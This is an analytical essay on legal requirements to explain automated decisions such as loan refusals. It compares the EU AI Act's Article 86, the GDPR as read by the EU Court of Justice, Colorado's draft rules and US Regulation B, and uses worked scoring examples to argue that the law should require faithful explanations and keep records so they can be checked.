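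The two most important clauses in the draft cover companies that don't understand their own systems. A deployer fails to comply with the statute if it is "not able to accurately explain" the principal reasons why the system influenced an adverse outcome. Unlike the Korean approach, this would not let a company use its model's opacity as an excuse. Under the draft, developers' instructions should also, as appropriate, help deployers work out which factors drove an output, since many deployers could not comply without that help.

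The department did not define a test of accuracy, though, and some of its model notices give little detail. In one, a student who receives half of a scholarship learns that the principal reasons were "your income, financial information contained in your bank statements, and your High School GPA". She doesn't learn whether her family earned too much or her grades were too low. A company may also withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so.

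These rules are not yet settled. The department issued a revised draft in October, and Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions went beyond the statute. One of them presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a competent reviewer may have reached the same conclusion independently. The logic is fair, but the objection to the rule seems weaker, because the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the review was independent. The affected person has no access to the records that would show whether it was.

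Crenshaw also wants companies to be able to withhold scores, arguing that people could use them to work out how a model operates. The requirement to give principal reasons seems open to the same complaint, that it exceeds the statute, because the legislature had dropped it. But the statute directs the attorney general to clarify what the notices must contain. The final rules are due by 1 January 2027.

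Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, a company gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if a fix is possible, according to the legislature's summary (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The August draft also exempts lenders that send a federal credit refusal notice from giving a separate set of reasons. They need only add the details about the system and the person's rights. The reasons a refused loan applicant in Colorado receives will therefore depend mainly on federal law.

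### How US lenders select their reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Congress added a duty to give reasons two years later. Regulation B contains the details. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes two purposes for the notices, making the lender's process transparent to the applicant and guarding against discrimination. The duty applies however the lender decides, whether by a loan officer's judgment or with a neural network.

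Regulation B requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons. It expressly rules out telling applicants only that they failed to reach the lender's minimum score, an answer that a bank in the EU could arguably give under Article 86.

In its official comments, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to requiring faithfulness. But a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

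The comments also describe two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. In either case, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

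The two-factor model from earlier shows why the choice matters. The score starts at −1, rises by 0.9 for each missed payment and falls by 0.03 for every thousand euros of income, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above zero. Someone with two missed payments and an income of €20,000 scores 0.2, so the bank refuses them. As before, the average applicant has half a missed payment and earns €40,000. Suppose that people who only just pass have two missed payments and earn €28,000 on average. A higher score means higher risk, so a positive gap counts against the applicant.

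| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Gap | Average, just passed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Income | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −0.84 | 0.24 |

If the applicant is compared with all applicants, the main reason is missed payments and the second is income, but if the comparison is with those who just passed, income is the only reason. A notice based on either comparison would be accurate and would follow a method that the comments allow.

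The first comparison uses the same subtraction as SHAP does on a model of this kind, although the comments are much older than SHAP. A complex model does not assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate each factor's share some other way.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest item from the regulation's sample checklist when the real reason was something else.

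Neither circular appears to be in effect today. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The law firm WBK reports in its *Federal Regulatory Developments* that the bureau withdrew multiple guidance items on refusal notices involving AI or complex models, a description that would also fit the 2023 circular. These items were part of a batch of 67 withdrawn documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

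The withdrawal probably changes practice more than law. The circulars interpreted Regulation B but did not amend it, so a lender that sends inaccurate reasons because it can't understand its own model still breaches the regulation. But the regulator no longer has a published position that such a lender must stop using the model, and lenders may reasonably conclude that the regulator is less likely to pursue them.

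### Are these notices good explanations?

They are rather poor ones. The applicant in the table could have got the loan with an income of about €27,000, or with one missed payment instead of two, but couldn't learn either fact from a notice that reads "income". The notice need not even include that the income was too low, though the applicant could guess this. With a factor like "number of accounts", they might not know whether to open one or close one.

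The notices are more useful for catching mistakes in the data. Someone who has never missed a payment but sees "missed payments" on a notice knows what to dispute. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate federal law, also helps by giving consumers 60 days to request more detail about negative information used against them.

An outsider can check the notices, however. A bank examiner with the application, the points and the averages can redo the subtraction and see whether the lender listed the right factors. Applicants can't do this, because the notice contains no numbers, but they can sue the lender under the Act and may obtain the records that way. Nobody could check "the main elements of the decision taken" by redoing a calculation, because Article 86 doesn't define one.

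Even the examiner can only confirm that the lender applied its chosen method correctly. As the table shows, another lawful method might have produced a different reason, and a lender could choose whichever method makes its refusals look better. The problem is worse with a complex model, because the lender must also choose how to estimate each factor's share, and the comments don't recommend a technique.

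## What would a complete explanation requirement have to specify?

An explanation requirement is testable if two people looking at the same records would agree on whether an explanation meets it. Regulation B comes fairly close because an examiner can redo the lender's subtraction, but lenders can still choose whom to compare the applicant with. A complete rule would have to settle at least ten such choices. The table lists them and shows how far Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, as the EU Court of Justice has interpreted it, and Article 86 of the AI Act settle each one.

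| Choice | Question | Does GDPR Art. 15(1)(h) settle it? | Does AI Act Art. 86 settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Who can demand the explanation? | Yes: the person whose data the controller processes | Yes, apart from the dispute over companies |
| Purpose | What should the recipient be able to do with it? | Yes, through the Court: understand and contest the decision | Only in a recital: exercise their rights |
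| Object | Is it about the model, the output or the whole decision? | Mostly: how the system reached this person's result | Partly: the system's role and the decision, but perhaps not how the model reached its output |
| Content | What information must it contain? | Partly: which personal data the controller used, and how | No: only "main elements" |
| Reference group | With whom does it compare the person? | No | No |
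| Faithfulness | How closely must it match the system, and on what measure? | Partly: it must describe what the controller actually did, but there is no measure or threshold | No |
| Stability | How alike must explanations of similar cases be? | No | No |
| Timing | When is it due? | Yes, through Art. 12: a month after the request, or three for complex ones | No |
| Records | What must the organisation keep so that others can check? | No, beyond a general duty to demonstrate compliance | No, though another article requires logs |
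| Responsibility | Who answers for a wrong explanation? | Yes: the controller | Partly: the deployer, with nothing on errors in the provider's tools |

The biggest gaps are in the technical rows. Neither article specifies the reference group, how stable an explanation must be, or how to measure its faithfulness, so an applicant who suspects that an explanation is wrong has no agreed way to show it.

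### What the two articles settle

The purpose of an explanation affects most of the other choices in the requirement. A loan applicant who suspects a mistake in their data needs to see the values the bank used. An applicant who wants to get a loan next year needs to know what to change, and one who suspects discrimination needs to know how the bank treated other people.

Article 15 does not state what the information is for, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of a credit agency's automated assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. That purpose clearly covers mistakes in the data, but it less clearly covers advice on the next application, since people can challenge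 a refusal without knowing how to avoid another one.

Article 86's purpose appears only in recital 171, which calls for a basis on which people can exercise their rights. BEUC argues that the Court's reading of the GDPR also applies to Article 86, because both provisions use the word "meaningful" and because the Court derived the right's scope from its purpose. Górski makes a similar argument about the Consumer Credit Directive, whose wording also resembles the GDPR's. A court would probably accept this reasoning about the purpose of the explanation, but it is less useful for interpreting "main elements", a phrase that has no counterpart in the GDPR.

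The Court requires controllers to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a specific result, according to the passage quoted in *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch adds that neither a bare formula nor an account of every step is adequate, and that the controller has to show which personal data it used and how. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the right is now known to require an account of how the person's data led to the result, sufficient to check and contest that result. This seems too optimistic, because several quite different accounts of the same refusal can fit that description.

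Article 86 is vaguer still about what an explanation must contain. Hospes and colleagues trace the article to a European Parliament version that would have given people the "main parameters" of the decision and "the related input data". The final text has "main elements" and doesn't mention input data, so a deployer could infer that it need not disclose which facts it fed into the system. Hospes and colleagues reject this reading because they count the data among the main elements. They add that people can't always get the inputs through a GDPR access request, since some are not personal data. They suggest that deployers should owe more detailed explanations for decisions that may do more harm. This is sensible, but a regulator couldn't use it to tell an adequate explanation from an inadequate one.

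### One refusal, several accurate explanations

Suppose that a bank uses the following formula (the numbers are invented, and this time a higher score is better):

Score = 40 + 5 × income in €10,000s + 2 × years at current address − 10 × missed payments

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who earns €24,000, has lived at the same address for one year and has missed one payment scores 40 + 12 + 2 − 10 = 44, so the bank refuses the loan.

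To explain the refusal, the bank could compare this person with the average applicant, who earns €30,000, has been at the same address for 6 years and has missed 0.2 payments. It could also compare this person with people who were only just approved. On average, they earn €26,000, have been at their address for 4.5 years and have also missed 0.2 payments.

| Factor | This applicant's points | Average applicant's points | Shortfall | Borderline approvals' points | Shortfall |
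| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 12 | 15 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| Years at address | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −2 | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| Total, with the starting 40 | 44 | 65 | 21 | 60 | 16 |

The main reason for the refusal is the short time at the address if the refused applicant is compared with the average applicant, but the missed payment if the comparison is with the borderline approvals. Both answers are accurate, and both explanations are complete because the three shortfalls in each comparison add up exactly to the difference in total score. Regulation B allows either reference group.

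The bank could also give a counterfactual. The applicant needs 16 more points, which could come from eight more years at the address, €32,000 more income, or having no missed payment and staying at the address three more years. Each of these counterfactuals is also accurate, as is any other mix of changes worth 16 points.

The explanations lead to different advice. An applicant who is told that the problem is a short time at their address might cancel a planned move, while one who is told about the missed payment might set up automatic payments. One who is given the income counterfactual might look for a job that pays more than twice as much. An applicant who fixes only the problem the bank named could still be refused. Without the missed payment, this applicant would score 54, which is still too low, and the score would be the same with six years at the address, the average for applicants.

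The bank may have its own preference. Young people and recent immigrants often haven't lived anywhere for long, so naming the address as the main reason might prompt questions about indirect discrimination, while "missed payments" sounds more like the applicant's own fault. A bank could choose the borderline comparison for that reason and still be telling the truth.

The legal wording does not specify which of these answers the bank must give. Under Article 86, the address, the missed payment, or both could plausibly be the "main elements". Under the GDPR, each answer describes principles that the bank actually applied. The CJEU came closest to specifying an answer when it suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual, meaning information on how far different personal data would have changed the result. But the Court offered this as one acceptable form of explanation, and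 did not say which counterfactual a controller should pick.

### What it would take to check the answer

The words "actually applied" do exclude some answers. If the bank named income as the main reason, it would be wrong, because income has the smallest shortfall in both comparisons. Anyone with the formula and the averages could show this.

When a model is complex and the bank can only estimate each factor's share, a rule would need a measure of faithfulness and a threshold. Suppose a bank explains its neural network with a simpler model that reproduces 95% of the network's decisions. That may be enough if the rule tests average agreement, but it doesn't help an applicant whose decision is in the other 5%. A rule could instead require the explanation to match the network's decision in the case it explains. The two models could still refuse an applicant for different reasons, so the rule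 might also have to test the reasons, for example by changing one input at a time and comparing the effects on both models.

An expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case, appointed by the Austrian court to work out what information the credit agency still had to give the customer, drew up a more testable requirement than any in the EU texts. According to the CJEU, the agency would have to disclose the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it had given the customer for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It would also have to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

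With such a list, the applicant in the example could redo the sum and get 44. They could also compare the shortfalls with any reference group they liked, not only the bank's. The Court of Justice did not adopt the list as a general standard. Its view that a bare formula is not enough is fair, since most people could do little with one, but a lawyer or a consumer group could use it. A complete rule might therefore require a plain explanation for the applicant and the calculation for whoever checks it.

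A good stability requirement would tolerate changes in an explanation that come from the model itself and forbid large changes that come from random sampling in the explanation method. Suppose a second applicant differs from the first only in having spent three years at their address instead of one. Compared with the average applicant, this applicant loses 6 points for time at the address and still loses 8 for the missed payment, so the main reason changes from the address to the missed payment. The formula correctly produces this change, and a rule that required similar people to receive the same main reason would force the bank to misinform one of them. Methods such as LIME, however, sample randomly and can give the same person different explanations on different runs.

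The rule would also have to fix the date to which the explanation refers, and require the bank to keep the model and the averages from that date. The GDPR's deadline runs from the request, which may come months after a refusal. By then the bank may have retrained its model, or different people may be applying. If the average time at an address fell from 6 years to 4.5, the applicant's address shortfall would drop from 10 points to 7, and the missed payment would become the main reason even though neither the model nor the applicant had changed. Article 26(6) of the AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but it does not require them to keep the reference group or the explanation they sent.

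*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards that would set out an explanation's limitations, and suggests that they could help organisations meet Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act. A card would be a sensible place to record the reference group and the model's version. A deadline for refusals would also help, because without one an applicant can't tell a slow reply from a refusal. BEUC wants deployers that think they owe no explanation to give reasons for refusing within a short, defined time.

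The requirement would also have to specify who answers for errors. Article 86 requires the deployer to give the explanation, but its wording doesn't address a bank that in good faith passes on a false explanation from the software company's tool. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on another company's system, substantially modifies the system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A bank that heavily reworks a scoring model it bought might then have to write the instructions it would otherwise have received.

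For a simple formula like the one above, a rule that settles all ten choices could still be short. Its purpose would be to let refused applicants check and contest the score. Within a month of a refusal, the bank would send the applicant the values it used, the points for each, and any shortfalls from the average points of the previous year's borderline approvals, in order of size. Applicants with the same values on the same day would receive the same explanation. The bank would keep the formula and the averages for as long as the applicant could sue, and would be responsible for mistakes no matter who made the software. An explanation would fail if recalculating it from the records put the factors in a different order or showed that any shortfall was wrong by more than a point. With a neural network, the points would have to be estimated, so the rule would also need to name an estimation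 method or set a standard for one.

### The 2023 gap analysis

The missing detail is also absent from documents other than the two EU articles. Nannini and colleagues looked for such gaps in official documents from the EU, the US and the UK, published from 2018 onwards. Their appendix lists 32 communications, reports and regulations, including the GDPR, two drafts of the AI Act and NIST's two reports on explanation. A separate list has 16 standards and similar documents, three of which are also in the main list. Seven of the 16 were still unfinished in February 2023.

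The researchers read the documents for common themes, such as explainability, transparency and trustworthiness, and compared the three jurisdictions. They then searched the research on algorithms, ethics and how people use computers to find where the policies differed from it. In this critical reading, they selected documents by relevance and availability and did not count how many had each gap, so words like "most" reflect their judgment.

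The review also excludes duties on people to justify business conduct to one another, and anything from before 2018. It therefore omits Regulation B, which is more specific than almost everything the review covers. The conclusion that policies rest on coarse notions of explanation applies to recent AI policy, and older laws on particular sectors may be more precise.

Their findings on definitions are partly out of date. They blamed the unclear terms partly on a lack of coordination between official bodies. For example, at the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards, one group was drafting a guide to explainable AI while another drafted a standard. The latest version of the AI Act they could examine was the member states' draft of November 2022. It did not include the right to an explanation that a parliamentary committee had proposed two months earlier, and the researchers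 concluded that the Act contained no clear explanation requirements for end users.

Article 86 has changed that. The final Act also distinguishes the deployer from the affected person, whereas the drafts referred to "users". But the Act still does not define "explanation", and Hospes and colleagues report that the legislature dropped a proposed definition of affected persons. The consolidated text published by the AI Act Service Desk marks no changes to Article 86 from the 2026 amendments.

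The researchers' findings on feasibility are less dated. They argued that a developer told to make a system explainable could not easily do so, because the instruction had no settled meaning and a suitable method might not exist. Each method works only for certain kinds of data, task and model. Most research was on deep learning, although many organisations still relied on older kinds of machine learning. The explanations these methods produced were often unfaithful to the model and inconsistent, and they could change after small alterations to the input. There was also no agreed benchmark for comparing methods.

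The final AI Act failed to specify what to do about these problems, which no law could have fixed directly. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) compares the earlier debate with the final text, and lists unstable explanations and the lack of a standard way to evaluate them among the obstacles. It also cites an argument by the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles that the GDPR does not allow a company to use a system it cannot feasibly explain. That would put the burden of poor methods on companies. The AI Act contains no explicit rule of this kind.

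Nannini and colleagues pointed to usability problems for both developers and the people who receive explanations. Developers may not know the methods or may use them wrongly, and recipients may misread explanations or trust them too much. Studies had found that people can be misled by an explanation that sounds factual and fits their existing beliefs. An applicant might therefore be satisfied with a false explanation, so a rule shouldn't measure compliance by asking applicants whether they are satisfied. Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but does not require anyone to test whether people understand them.

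The finding that holds up best is Nannini and colleagues' observation that Article 13 of the draft Act largely left providers to decide how explainable to make their systems. They expected companies with little interest in explainability to choose whatever was easiest, especially where explanations took time and computing power. Companies could also draw attention to the parts of a system that looked good, or describe it vaguely without telling people what they could do about a decision.

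The final Article 13 still leaves providers much of this freedom because it includes the words "where applicable". Article 86 then leaves the deployer to decide which elements are the main ones, such as the address or the missed payment in the credit example. The researchers thought that the AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, might make false explanations legally risky, because people could use them as evidence in court.

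They recommended that future policies define their terms precisely and be flexible enough to keep up with research but specific enough to enforce. The Court of Justice could provide some of this detail for Article 86, though probably not soon. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a request from a court in Sofia with 17 questions, some about transparency. A telecoms company had sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86. Adam Leon Smith, one of the three researchers behind the gap analysis, found a second request concerning the article. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) concluded in May that neither case could succeed on that basis yet. The Bulgarian case looks unpromising anyway, because Annex III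 does not list the calculation of phone bills.

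## Why do the texts leave the detail out?

There are good reasons for a law not to name an explanation method or set a numerical threshold for faithfulness, but they don't justify the most serious gap in Article 86, the lack of a duty to explain decisions accurately. Lawmakers put some of their reasons on record, and other suggested reasons are guesses about their motives. The AI Act's drafting history helps test both, because successive versions show which details an EU institution once adopted and which later disappeared.

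### How the right to an explanation entered the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal gave affected people no right to an explanation. AlgoSoc quotes the explanatory memorandum, in which the Commission argued that testing, risk management and human oversight would make wrong or biased decisions less likely. If a system infringed someone's rights anyway, its transparency and traceability would help them get redress, presumably under existing EU and national law.

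This omission fits the model the Commission followed. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace the core of the Act to EU product safety law and note that the Act treats AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes. This approach works well for lifts and toys, since someone hurt by a faulty lift wants compensation and a safer lift. But someone refused a loan usually wants to know why the lender refused it.

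In September 2022, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted 17 to 1 to propose adding the missing right. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) would have given people an explanation automatically, together with the decision. The committee also rewrote Article 13 to require providers to use "all technical means available", according to the generally acknowledged state of the art, to make outputs interpretable. Deployers would have had to know enough about the system to explain its decisions to affected people. The committee evidently saw that "state of the art" was vague, because it told the planned European AI Board to issue common criteria for it.

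The Council, which represents the member states, left out the committee's changes on explanation that November, according to Nannini and colleagues. They report that it added some detail to the instructions for use, such as illustrative examples and figures on how a system performs for particular groups, but that in Article 14 it turned a requirement to interpret the system's characteristics into a possibility. They conclude that the Council had shifted the emphasis from answering people's demands for explanations to traceability and oversight. In its press release, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Council called its text a "delicate balance" that would boost innovation and the uptake of AI.

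Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The amendments, which the EU's legal database EUR-Lex shows beside the Commission's proposal, kept the committee's version of Article 13 but narrowed the right to an explanation. Negotiations with the Council and the Commission narrowed that right further.

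| | Legal Affairs Committee, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | Any AI system within the Act's scope | High-risk systems | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Who explains | Provider or user (now "deployer") | Deployer | Deployer |
| When | Automatically, with the decision | On request | On request, with no deadline |
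| What, besides the system's role | Main parameters and related input data | Main parameters and related input data | Main elements of the decision |
| Kinds of harm that count | Health, safety, fundamental rights, socio-economic well-being, other rights under the Act | The same | Health, safety, fundamental rights |
| Relation to the GDPR | Not stated | Applies alongside it | Applies only where EU law does not already give the right |

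The limit to Annex III was already in the compromise text of February 2024, which *A Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces. A late change from a right to "request" an explanation to a right to "obtain" one helped affected people, because a deployer could arguably have satisfied the earlier wording by letting people ask. AlgoSoc was still quoting "request" in April 2024, but the version published that July, available in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), uses "obtain".

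Two of the deletions matter to a refused loan applicant. Lawyers disagree about whether purely financial harm triggers Article 86, and the deleted words "socio-economic well-being" would probably have settled that in the applicant's favour. Parliament had also tied the right to its stronger version of Article 13, so that a bank could expect its software supplier to equip it to explain refusals. The final Act has no such link. MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* criticises Article 86 for placing the duty on the deployer and neglecting the developer.

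### Did the negotiators choose vague words on purpose?

Vague wording often helps opponents agree, and "main elements" looks like a typical result. Parliament could tell its supporters that the phrase covered the factors behind a score, while a government worried about burdens on business could read it as requiring much less.

This is an inference, though. The three institutions settled the final text in informal negotiations, and the successive versions give no reasons for the change from "main parameters" to "main elements". The change may also have an innocent explanation, since Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help, and a human decision doesn't really have parameters. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) calls the wording of the GDPR "intentionally vague", but vague wording is weak evidence of what its drafters intended. The right to an explanation also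 attracted little public argument. AlgoSoc says that it entered the Act "relatively quietly", while people fought over banned uses and generative AI. BEUC, the consumer federation, says that it had called for the right. In a Cardiff University blog post, *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation*, a supporter of the right says they don't know why it took so long to arrive.

Bargaining is a plausible reason for the loss of the input data, but a poor one for the lack of a faithfulness duty. Parliament's text and its committee's both asked for a "clear and meaningful" explanation, as Article 86 still does. Neither required the explanation to match what the system did, so the negotiators had no such requirement to trade away.

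The GDPR may have made the vagueness easier to accept. Kaminski and Selbst cite the chapter *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2026) for a "hydraulic effect" between Article 86 and other law, including Article 22 of the GDPR. The last row of the table is consistent with this effect. Under the final wording, Article 86 covers less whenever a court reads the GDPR broadly, so negotiators had less reason to perfect it.

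### Business interests and secrecy

Companies benefit from vague duties to provide explanations. Nannini's review of the academic literature finds broad agreement that organisations have strong incentives to limit disclosure in order to protect their algorithms, data and competitive position. But this doesn't show that companies caused the vagueness.

There is little evidence of lobbying on this point. BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of employers' organisations, commented on the Council's text a week before ministers adopted it. It remained "gravely troubled" by the overall direction of the Act but specifically praised the definition of AI and the classification of high-risk systems. Those provisions affect how many companies must give an explanation, not what the explanation must contain.

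Concern for secrecy is easier to document in the rules on inspections. The Commission had proposed letting authorities see a system's source code if they needed it to assess compliance and gave reasons. Parliament's amendment would instead have given them access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after every other reasonable method had failed. The authority would have had to treat the information as confidential and delete it after the investigation. So Parliament, which pushed hardest for explanations, also wanted to protect companies from inspectors.

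Secrecy can justify withholding some details from an applicant, and courts have had to decide how much, but it can't justify an inaccurate explanation. A bank that is willing to tell an applicant that income was the main reason for a refusal has little reason to object to a rule requiring that explanation to be true. A duty to keep records for an inspector also reveals nothing to competitors.

### Neutrality and unsettled science

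EU lawmakers defended technology neutrality in Recital 15 of the GDPR, which states that the protection of individuals should not depend on the techniques used, since companies could otherwise escape the law by changing technique. Lawmakers who name specific methods also risk picking ones that are soon superseded. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and researchers published SHAP, an explanation method, in 2017, so a list of the leading methods would have been out of date before the GDPR applied in May 2018.

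This is a good argument against naming SHAP in a law, but a neutral law can still be demanding. Parliament's version of Article 13 named no method and would have required providers to use all available means. (That was probably too demanding. A provider could never be sure that it had used them all.)

Article 15 of the AI Act offers a better approach. The Commission's original proposal required providers to declare a system's level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use, but didn't choose the metrics. Parliament wanted measurement and benchmarking bodies to help develop guidance on how to measure accuracy. Article 13 could have treated explanations the same way. It could have required a software company to state how its tool produces explanations, how often they match the model, and how the company tested this, so that a bank would know these things before buying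 a scoring system.

Accuracy is arguably easier to measure than the quality of an explanation. A bank can wait and see who defaults, but there is no agreed test of a good explanation. Nannini and colleagues suggest that this lack of consensus may be one cause of the coarse wording in policy documents, though the AI Act's drafters don't seem to have given it as their reason. It is still a good reason not to write a threshold such as 95% into law, because a model that scores well on one measure of faithfulness may do badly on another.

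But researchers agree that explanations should not be false, even though they disagree about how to measure faithfulness. If a bank blames an applicant's income and its model never used income, the explanation fails on any sensible measure. The Cardiff post goes further and, much as Selbst and Powles did for the GDPR, argues against using systems that can't be explained, at least where the stakes are high. Such a rule could lead to more mistakes if the alternatives are less accurate. Without it, though, much of the harm from poor explanation methods falls on the people affected by the decisions.

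Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, point to another detail that policy makers often overlook: whether an explanation comes from an interpretable model or from a post-hoc method. The three work for a company that develops explainable models, so they have an interest in which approach policy favours. But a law could require companies to disclose which one they use without favouring either, and it's hard to think of a good reason not to. Witzel and colleagues also find that academic papers treat explainability with more nuance than policy documents do, probably because the subject is technical. Drafters may therefore have left out some of the detail because they didn't know to ask for it.

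### Leaving the detail to standards

The best-documented reason for the missing detail is the EU's usual division of labour in product law. The legislature states essential requirements, and standards bodies work out how to meet them. Kaminski and Selbst call the AI Act a "legal exoskeleton" around a softer core of technical standards. The European standards bodies are private, though EU law governs their work. The system also relies heavily on manufacturers, on the theory that they know their products best, and most providers of Annex III systems may certify their own compliance. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) finds no tangible thresholds for transparency in the Act, and expects the new bodies the Act creates, such as the AI Office, to help define them.

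Relying on standards is sensible for many products. Engineers know more than members of parliament about how strong a lift cable should be, for example. But they have no special knowledge of how much explanation a bank owes an applicant it has refused, because that depends on how one weighs the applicant's interests against the bank's. Kaminski and Selbst warn that relying on standards in this way threatens both the substance of the law and its legitimacy.

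The division of labour also doesn't excuse the gaps in Article 86, even if it can excuse those in Article 13. Under Article 40, the presumption of compliance covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, which include Article 13 but not Article 86. A standard could help a software company build a system that its customers can interpret, but following it would not create a presumption that a bank had given an applicant the "main elements" of a decision.

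### Do different people need different explanations?

Different people clearly need different explanations. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system wants to know whether to trust its output for this patient. A loan applicant wants grounds to contest a refusal, and an inspector wants to reproduce the result. Nannini and colleagues add developers, who mostly use explanations to find faults. A single explanation for all of them would be too long for the applicant and still lack detail the inspector needs. *The Right to Explanation*, a legal article that finds structural weaknesses in Article 86, also argues for context-sensitive implementation.

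However, the AI Act already has separate provisions for authorities, deployers and affected persons. Context is a reason to have all three, but it doesn't explain why each is vague. Article 86 alone covers students, job applicants, asylum seekers and borrowers. Different factors matter to each group, so a single list of required factors would work badly. But people in all these groups may need to contest a decision, and they can't do so effectively with a false account of it.

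### Broad rules and ethics washing

Some scholars of regulation would defend broad wording even if lawmakers knew exactly what they wanted. Julia Black, a British legal scholar known for her work on principles-based regulation, has analysed the advantages of this approach, in which the law states a broad aim and companies decide how to meet it. Broad principles last longer than detailed rules, adapt to cases nobody foresaw, and make it harder to obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

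A bank could follow a detailed rule on explanations and still mislead an applicant. In the earlier example, the applicant fell 10 points short of the average for time at their address and 8 points short for a missed payment. A rule that required the bank to report the factor with the largest shortfall would make it name time at the address. Suppose the bank replaces that factor with two similar ones, years at the address and years in the town, each with half the weight. The applicant might now fall 5 points short on each, so the bank would report the missed payment instead, although the model treats people much as before. A principle that the bank must not mislead the applicant about why it refused the loan would be harder to satisfy this way.

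Black also stresses that principles-based regulation needs trust and continuing discussion between the regulator and companies about what the principles require. The GDPR eventually got something like this from regulators and courts, though the Court of Justice didn't settle the meaning of "meaningful information" until 2025, almost seven years after the law began to apply. Article 86 is in a weaker position because, as Kaminski and Selbst note, the AI Act's institutions focus on products in the market rather than on hearing cases about fundamental rights, so it's less clear who would develop the principle.

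The economics of lawmaking also favour more detail here. In a 1992 article that Kaminski and Selbst cite, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that detailed rules cost more to write, while broad ones cost more each time someone applies them. Detailed rules therefore make most sense for situations that keep recurring, such as loan refusals, which banks issue every day for much the same reasons.

Critics make the harsher charge that vagueness permits ethics washing, in which an organisation advertises its principles without changing what it does. Nannini and colleagues argue that ambiguous terms and procedures create opportunities for this, especially where people have no legal recourse. For example, a bank could publish a commitment to explainable AI and then tell every refused applicant that "several factors" contributed to the decision.

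The mechanism is plausible. The evidence comes from reading policy documents, so it shows that companies have the opportunity, but not how many take it. The charge is strongest against voluntary principles, because a court can eventually reject the bank's reading of a binding article, though the bank chooses its own reading until then. More detail wouldn't necessarily help, since the bank with the split address factor is also washing and has a detailed rule to point to. A duty of accuracy, together with records that can prove a breach, would make washing difficult.

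### What a neutral law could still require

A legislature can defend leaving out the method because technology changes, the numerical threshold because the measures are in dispute, and a fixed list of factors because a credit refusal differs from an asylum decision. Leaving out the choice of reference group is harder to defend. Fixing one group for every sector would be a mistake, but a law could at least require companies to disclose which group they used.

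None of these reasons covers the absence of a stated purpose, a duty of faithfulness or a duty to keep the relevant records. An additional sentence in Article 86 could have supplied all of them:

*The explanation must enable the affected person to contest the decision and must accurately describe the factors that led to it, and the deployer must keep the records needed to check it.*

This does not name a technology or set a threshold. Courts and regulators would still have to decide hard cases, but they could deal with easy ones immediately, such as when a bank gives as its reason a factor its model never used. US credit law has long required accurate reasons without prescribing a single method for finding them, and the Court of Justice required an account of the principles "actually applied" without choosing a metric.

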